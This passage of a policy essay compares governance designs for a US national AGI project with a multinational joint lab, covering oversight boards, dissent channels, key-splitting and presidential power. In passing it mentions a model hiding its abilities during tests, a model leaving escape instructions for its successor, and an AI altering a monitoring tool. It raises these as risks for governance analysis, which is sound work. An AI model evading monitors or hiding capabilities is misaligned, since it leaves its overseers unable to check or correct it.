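Less urgent disagreements would go through a dissent channel like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's. A three-person panel, ideally of experts from outside the dissenter's chain of command, would try to settle the question, and the dissenter could appeal. Employees who used such channels have sometimes suffered retaliation even where the rules forbade it, so a representative could argue the case to keep the dissenter anonymous. American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger", which is hard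 to prove for a risk nobody has seen before. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests considering protection for anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up makes a catastrophe less likely.

The design also separates auditors from risk estimators. The auditors would check whether staff followed the rules and whether the safety methods worked. A special inspector general could lead them, like the one who monitored reconstruction in Afghanistan. The risk team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at every checkpoint and several steps ahead. It would not decide what to do about the risk, because people who make that decision may skew their estimates to suit it. The team's estimates could still be badly wrong, because experts disagree widely about these probabilities.

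AI could soon produce research faster than all these reviewers can check it. If it made research 30 times faster, the project might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review, so a review team of 20 would have to grow to at least 600. The board would therefore approve hard limits on how far AI may speed up the project's research and how much authority AI systems may receive.

### Who would restrain the government?

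The design's largest gap is concentration of power, which Hastings-Woodhouse leaves out of scope but urges others to take seriously. The design does limit the board to technical safety, partly to keep its members from becoming too powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that the project prepare for an attempted coup by its own staff, with emergency shutdowns or military intervention if necessary.

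These measures would help protect against a disloyal engineer but not a disloyal president. The president would nominate the board, command the troops and control the strategic use of the AI. If the president wanted a model to track political opponents and it did so reliably, the board would have no grounds to object, because the model would be technically safe. Anthropic could at least refuse a similar request and go to court. The design also doesn't specify whether the president could dismiss board members who voted against a training run.

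Congress's one existing source of information would be the Pentagon's inspector general, who could investigate the project if it were a defence contract. The Pentagon would have to send the findings to Congress twice a year, but the public version would leave out anything that might threaten national security, which in a secret AGI project could be most of the findings.

### MIRI's ratings

Barnett and Scher, of MIRI, rate a US national project as high-risk on three of the four dangers they consider. The fourth danger they list is lock-in, where harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent.

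| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Lightly regulated private development | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter one another by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

By these ratings, moving from private development to a national project would reduce the risk of misuse, increase the risks of war and lock-in, and leave the risk of losing control as high as before. Misuse would become less likely because the government could keep dangerous models away from terrorists and apply safeguards in one place. The risk of losing control would stay high because Barnett and Scher expect misaligned superintelligence by default, and a race leaves little time to notice problems. War would become more likely because other countries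 might see the project as a weapons programme and threaten or sabotage it. If the project succeeded anyway, the US could impose its terms on the world, or someone inside the project could seize power.

They list seven ways in which the project could fail. China could overtake it, dangerous abilities could spread, or a war could start. Progress could stall for lack of chips or ideas, or the AI could be misaligned. Superintelligence might not give the US a decisive advantage, for example if nuclear deterrence still worked. Finally, the government could abuse its power or be unable to act for political reasons. If the project had an 80% chance of avoiding each failure, and the failures were independent, it would avoid all seven only 21% of the time. Some failures are much worse than others, though, since a stalled project would waste money but losing control of the AI might kill everyone.

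The ratings assume a project that races for global dominance. A project that obeyed a board like Hastings-Woodhouse's would race less, so it might deserve a lower rating for loss of control. But other governments could not easily verify that the board was real, so the risk of war might hardly change. Barnett and Scher do see one advantage in centralisation, which is that the US would have fewer developers to stop if it later decided to halt development. The project could then work on enforcing a halt instead.

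### The case for a national project

Supporters of a national project think the US should reach superintelligence before its adversaries and use the lead to prevent others from building dangerous AI. Barnett and Scher draw their description of this strategy mainly from essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei. Amodei argued that democracies should keep an advantage over authoritarian rivals, but this does not require a government takeover. He has since asked for slower progress.

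A more practical argument for nationalisation is security, as researchers at RAND found that companies may be unable to protect model weights from well-resourced states without government help. A single project could also set one standard for pausing, so no American company could gain by ignoring it. In 2025, Anthropic's policy allowed it to relax its safeguards if a less careful developer was pulling ahead. But the government could address both problems without taking over the companies, by guarding their data centres and making the same rules binding on all of them.

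Others support nationalisation as a way to take power from the companies' owners. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls on the American left to expropriate a dangerous industry that is becoming part of the security state. But without civilian limits, expropriation would give the security state complete control. Adam Thierer opposes government control altogether in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, and argues that every major technological revolution has produced similar demands in the name of safety or security.

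Supporters and opponents disagree most about how hard alignment is and how large the American lead is. Delay could let an authoritarian government build superintelligence first if alignment is easy and China is close, but if alignment is hard, whichever country builds it first will lose control of it.

Governments have misjudged such races before. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that they had taken too many risks because of wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model caused a panic in Washington and on the stock market, though later analysis suggested that its performance fit existing trends. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore have a division separate from the builders track China's progress, since the builders could use an alarming estimate to justify going faster.

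## Which recommendations carry over to a nationalised project?

Safeguards against models that hide their abilities during tests should also work in a national project, because such a model is equally dangerous whether one government owns it or nine do. But a rule that lets the Netherlands reject a decision doesn't carry over to a project that the Netherlands isn't part of.

### A test for each rule

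One way to sort the recommendations is by what each depends on. Rules that address uncertainty about the technology carry over. Rules that rely on several states monitoring one another need a domestic monitor in a national project. Rules that rely on the lab having no close rival may fail in a race.

None of the published designs applies this test. The verdicts in the table are inferences, except where the last column names a source that recommends the rule for a national project or for any developer.

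| Recommendation | What it depends on | In a national project | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and safety cases | Uncertainty about what a model can do | Carry over | Hastings-Woodhouse |
| Independent audit | Builders knowing more than their overseers | Carries over, if the auditors have a separate employer | Hastings-Woodhouse; the condition is an inference |
| Dissent channel | Junior staff seeing problems first | Carries over | Hastings-Woodhouse |
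| Decision register | Uncertainty about which decisions will matter later | Carries over, with secret contents if necessary | Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Stopping is easier than starting | Catastrophes being irreversible | Carries over, but rivals make long pauses costly | Hastings-Woodhouse; the cost is an inference |
| Model specification that bars personal loyalty | Uncertainty about leaders' aims, and members checking one another | The text carries over; the checking needs a substitute | Inference |
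| Approval by six of nine founders | States watching one another | Needs a substitute | Inference |
| Split keys and kill switches | States watching one another | Need a substitute | Inference |
| Checking each model before building the next | No close rival | May fail in a race | Inference |
| Votes by national equity | Several owners | Does not carry over | Inference |
| Data centres abroad | Several host countries | Does not carry over | Inference |
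| Benefit shares as the price of membership | Countries choosing whether to join | Does not carry over | Inference |

MacAskill's plan for a joint lab, published by Forethought, attributes most of the gains to giving the lab a monopoly on AGI and making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A national project could have a monopoly only within its country's borders, and its protection against dictatorship would depend entirely on the substitutes.

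One reason for sharing benefits still applies to a nationalised project, even though other countries would not be members. MacAskill wants countries outside the lab to gain from it so that they have less reason to steal model weights, spy or race. A purely American project would alarm more countries, so it would have a stronger reason to pay them for restraint, though Congress might be reluctant to approve the payments.

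### Rules that only partly carry over

Auditors need the same access in a national project as in a joint lab. But in a national project, the government that pays the builders would also pay the auditors, whereas nine governments could pay a joint lab's auditors.

The US could reduce this problem by using auditors who report to Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the government's Covid-19 vaccine effort in 2021 and could examine an AGI project too. But the GAO probably lacks the technical expertise, so Congress would have to build an expert team in advance.

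The AI's specification is harder to transfer. A government might accept a ban on loyalty to one person, but it would be very unlikely to adopt the ban on loyalty to one country in MacAskill's draft treaty. Yet "loyal to the United States" doesn't specify who represents the country when the president and Congress disagree. A national specification could avoid this problem by setting out procedures. The AI might take orders only from certain offices, refuse any order that a court had blocked, and tell both parties in Congress if someone asked for help staying in power illegally.

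A nationalised project would still need someone to check that the finished model followed those rules. In a joint lab, the other founders would do this. In a national project, the party out of power has the strongest reason to check the model for a hidden loyalty to the president, so experts that party trusts would need access to the weights and the training data.

Rivals complicate the rule that stopping should be easier than starting. Suppose each new American model waits two months for its safety case to pass, while a Chinese project seven months behind never waits. Three such waits would leave the US one month ahead, and a fourth would put it behind. A joint lab would have the same problem, though it might begin with a longer lead.

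A milder response than a full pause would lose less. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, suggest setting thresholds in advance for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading the AI it already had. They think capabilities might even then improve much faster than today. A national project could follow the same rule and keep its computers in use while it held back the dangerous work, but it would lose some ground to a rival that didn't hold back.

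### Who could replace the other founders?

In MacAskill's plan, six of the nine founders must approve major decisions and any unlocking of the model weights. A national project could divide those powers among domestic institutions, allies or both.

| Who would hold the power | Why the president couldn't simply give them orders | How the president might get round them |
|---|---|---|
| Expert board | The law gives the board its own authority | Dismiss members or leave seats empty |
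| Leaders of Congress | Voters and their own parties choose them | Classify the evidence, or rely on party loyalty |
| Courts | Federal judges hold office for life | Act before a case reaches them, or ignore the ruling |
| Opposition party | It gains by exposing abuses | Withhold documents and witnesses |
| Allied governments | They are outside the president's command | Expel their staff, or threaten to end defence cooperation |

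Splitting the key to the model weights among more people helps only if the president doesn't control them. Suppose five agency heads each held a share, and any three could unlock the weights together. A president who could dismiss them could replace those who refused, so splitting the key would add little protection.

A better division would give one share each to the president, a congressional leader from each party, a panel of judges and an allied government. If any three shares could unlock the models, the president and a loyal party leader would need only one more. If the project required four, they would need two of the remaining three. But then any two holders could lock the government out of its models by withholding their shares, perhaps during a war.

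American courts might not accept this division. In a 2026 ruling on dismissals, the Supreme Court treated all executive power as the president's. By the same reasoning, judges and members of Congress might have no right to control a working government project. Congress would probably be in a stronger legal position if it set conditions by law, such as refusing to fund any large training run that the expert board had not approved.

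Most of these substitutes also require institutions that some states lack. China could adopt checkpoints and safety cases for the same technical reasons as the US, but it has no opposition party or independent courts to hold a key.

### If the president appoints the overseers

The expert board is the most important domestic substitute, but the US Supreme Court weakened it on 29 June 2026 by ruling 6–3 that Congress may not prevent the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss the members of dozens of similar boards at will.

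Fixed terms would therefore do little to protect a board that could forbid a training run, because the president could dismiss its members as soon as they voted against one. The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its "distinct historical tradition", which a new AGI board would lack. An advisory board might have a better claim to protection, since the ruling concerns officials who use executive power, but it could not stop a training run.

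Congress still has other tools. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate approval of nominees, minimum attendance for a vote, and supermajority rules. If the president's party holds a bare majority of a board's seats, a supermajority rule requires at least one member from outside that party to agree.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of the models for the proposed AGI board, shows how empty seats can defeat such rules. It has five seats and oversees about 100 facilities. In 2025 the GAO warned that the board could fall to one member that October and lose its power to issue recommendations or hold hearings on critical safety issues. Shetty (2025), in *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk*, reports that the board had been down to two members since January and that one left on 18 October. The remaining member and the staff continued the board's work at limited capacity.

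The weapons facilities did not need the board's permission to operate, so the empty seats restricted the overseers and not the facilities. An AGI law could make vacancies restrict the project instead, by requiring four votes to start any training run, however many of the board's five seats were filled. With two seats vacant, the three remaining members could not approve a run even if they all wanted to, so the president would gain nothing by dismissing members. If the law only allowed the board to halt runs, dismissing its members would remove that check on the project.

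This default would have drawbacks. A hostile Senate could stop the project by refusing to confirm anyone, and the Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all. The law could soften the effect by letting the project keep using models the board had already approved. A president might also fill the other party's seats with supposed independents who always agreed with the White House. Opposition leaders could propose candidates, but the president might be free to ignore them.

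Congress could also make the project's legal authority expire every year unless renewed. Justice Neil Gorsuch observed in the June ruling that Congress may need enough votes to override a veto if it wants to reduce the power of existing agencies. An expiring law avoids that problem because the president can't veto Congress's decision not to renew it. But members would find it hard to let the project lapse if they believed China was months behind.

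### If the president classifies the evidence

Opposition members often can't make anyone answer their questions. In August 2026, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). In a national project, the witnesses would work for the president and the answers could be secret.

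Cross-party seats on a committee are therefore a weak safeguard unless the minority can act alone. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, recommends that members of both houses address the dangers of automated AI research together. For a national project, the law could let a fixed share of the committee's members, such as a third, summon witnesses and demand documents. A minority could also use that power to harass the project, so the law might limit how often members could use it.

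A secret project could publish how many of its decisions changed after someone challenged them, without describing a single model. Rosenbacke and colleagues hold that this number is the most revealing measure of control. For example, the project might report that the register had 40 new entries in a quarter, that staff had challenged nine of those decisions and that three had changed. If none changed for a year, Congress would have a reason to ask why. However, managers could improve the number by staging trivial challenges.

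### If the president uses force

Boards and courts have no troops, so if the president sent soldiers into a data centre to run a model the board had rejected, the law would matter only if people obeyed it. A simple rule would make it easier to obey, because an engineer who knows that it is a crime to start a run without four recorded votes doesn't have to judge the president's motives before refusing.

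That protection lasts only as long as the project needs engineers, so Congress would have to create these safeguards before the project automated its own work.

Allied observers are harder for a president to intimidate. Even without a vote, they could watch the data centres and tell their governments if the project ignored its board. The president could expel them, but that would warn their governments, and allies that still controlled chip supplies could respond. Observers might miss a violation at a site they did not know about. Chips that stop working unless allies renew their licences would give allied governments much more power, but they probably won't be common until the 2030s, and a president could refuse to buy them.

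### One decision in two structures

The decision to let a new model automate AI research inside the lab is a good test of both designs, because no customer or outside regulator has to see the model first. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Fist and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment on an open safety problem in which AI models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given similar time. They cite a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, and also note that Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent speed-up in overall progress by August.

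Suppose a lab has trained a model that can design and run most experiments, and the director wants to use thousands of copies to build the model's successor. Fist and colleagues warn that humans might lose control of an AI system that develops the next one, and that a growing gap between a lab's own AI and everyone else's might give the lab's leaders too much power.

| Stage | Joint lab | National project |
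|---|---|---|
| Is approval necessary? | Yes, if "deploy" includes use inside the lab | Yes, this is a named checkpoint |
| Who checks the evidence? | Outside experts and the founders' own evaluators | Audit and risk teams, then the board |
| Who approves? | Two thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | A supermajority of the board |
| What limits the work? | A scaling policy that members have yet to write | Limits on speed and on the authority of AI systems |
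| Who can stop it? | A duty officer, then any two founders | Any technical worker or the president; the board decides on a longer pause |
| Where could it fail? | The US treats it as an ordinary decision | The president overrides the board, or members accept weak evidence |

The joint-lab column combines MacAskill's plan with safeguards suggested in earlier sections, while most of the national column comes from Hastings-Woodhouse.

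The joint lab could fail before anyone votes, because the draft treaty does not define deployment. MacAskill's major decisions include "when to deploy a model". If that covers only release to outsiders, the US, with 52% of the votes, can approve automated research inside the lab on its own, and the founders might never discuss a decision that matters more than any release.

If they did vote, eight governments would have their own reasons to ask who would control the results. Japan might refuse unless its engineers could see the same research as the Americans. Even if the founders approved, the safeguard could detect a problem without stopping it. Suppose that two weeks after the vote, a German engineer notices that the AI has altered a monitoring tool. Germany and Canada order a pause, but the US, which hosts half the computers, says China is too close behind and keeps its half running.

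The national design defines the decision much better. The board would have to approve each research use, and it could allow safety research while forbidding work on a more capable model, though in practice the two overlap. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it better at research, so the project could learn how to build a more capable model while doing only approved research.

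Faster research would make this harder to notice. If the AI made research five times faster, a quarterly report would cover progress that used to take 15 months. The project's reports triggered by growth in capability would therefore matter more than its scheduled ones.

If the director then asks to automate everything and two of the five board members refuse, the request falls one vote short. Dismissing them won't help the president if the law counts empty seats in the total, but the president can still declare an emergency and order the work to begin. Engineers may obey because they also fear China, and no foreign government has anyone inside the project to report it. Even if the president obeys the law, the board may judge only technical safety, not who would gain power.

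MacAskill's plan is better on who must agree, and Hastings-Woodhouse's on what they must agree on. A joint lab's treaty should name internal use for AI research as a major decision. A national law should give someone besides the board, perhaps a bipartisan committee, the right to refuse because of how the project would distribute power.

### From a national project to a joint one

A government might start alone during a crisis and admit allies later. Forethought argues that a US-led joint project would significantly reduce catastrophic risk compared with a purely American one, so it would be a mistake to make that change harder than necessary. Neither MacAskill's plan nor Hastings-Woodhouse's design covers this path, but both suggest rules a national project could adopt from the start:

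- The government owns the models and can transfer its contracts to an international body.
- The project keeps records of training and decisions that nobody can alter, and later members may inspect them.
- The specification refers to lawful procedures that allies could join, and does not tell the AI to favour Americans over them.
- The key system can issue shares to new holders.
- If the project sells equity, it keeps enough back for allies to buy a meaningful stake.

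The records would be hardest to replace later. A country that joined in the third year would want to know whether someone had given the first models a hidden loyalty, and whether later models had inherited it. Its evaluators might never find out without the original training data.

Sharing keys would not remove the US's advantage as first owner, because it would probably have complete copies of every model trained before the allies joined and could secretly keep one after promising to delete them all. New members could be sure of sharing control only over models trained after they joined, and only if the lab moved that training to sites they could inspect.

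Allies could begin with work that reveals fewer secrets. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a separate project to develop ways of checking compliance with AI treaties, possibly at Sandia, one of the US government's national laboratories. Its staff would need less strict security clearances than the people building AGI, and Britain and other countries could take part. The US and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1988, when they jointly tested seismic methods for verifying limits on nuclear tests. Fist and colleagues also recommend building a fully verifiable data centre. If the national project later moved some of its training there, allies would already know how to inspect it.

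The government would also need a reason to keep its promise to admit allies. It could set a date for admitting them, as Intelsat's founders did for replacing their first rules. But a country with a growing lead in AI might prefer to wait, and the allies' threats to withhold chips would become weaker the longer it waited.

A fixed date alone could therefore come too late. The law could instead forbid the project to pass the automated research checkpoint until it had offered allies membership on published terms. The US would then have to make the offer while it still needed allies' chips and engineers. Allies might try to delay the checkpoint by bargaining for more, so the law could require a genuine offer without requiring them to accept it. An independent body would have to judge whether the offer was genuine, because a president who wanted to continue alone could propose terms that no ally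 would accept.

Barnett and Scher consider a similar sequence for a halt, in which the US would stop its own frontier development first and then use its lead to negotiate with others. Stopping would be a sacrifice, and therefore evidence that the US took the danger seriously. A national project that paused before automating its research could send the same signal to potential members, but only if it let them verify the pause. Barnett and Scher also ask whether some security measures could do harm by hiding AI development from other countries. If a project admitted nobody until it was ready to share, its allies might no longer believe what it told them.
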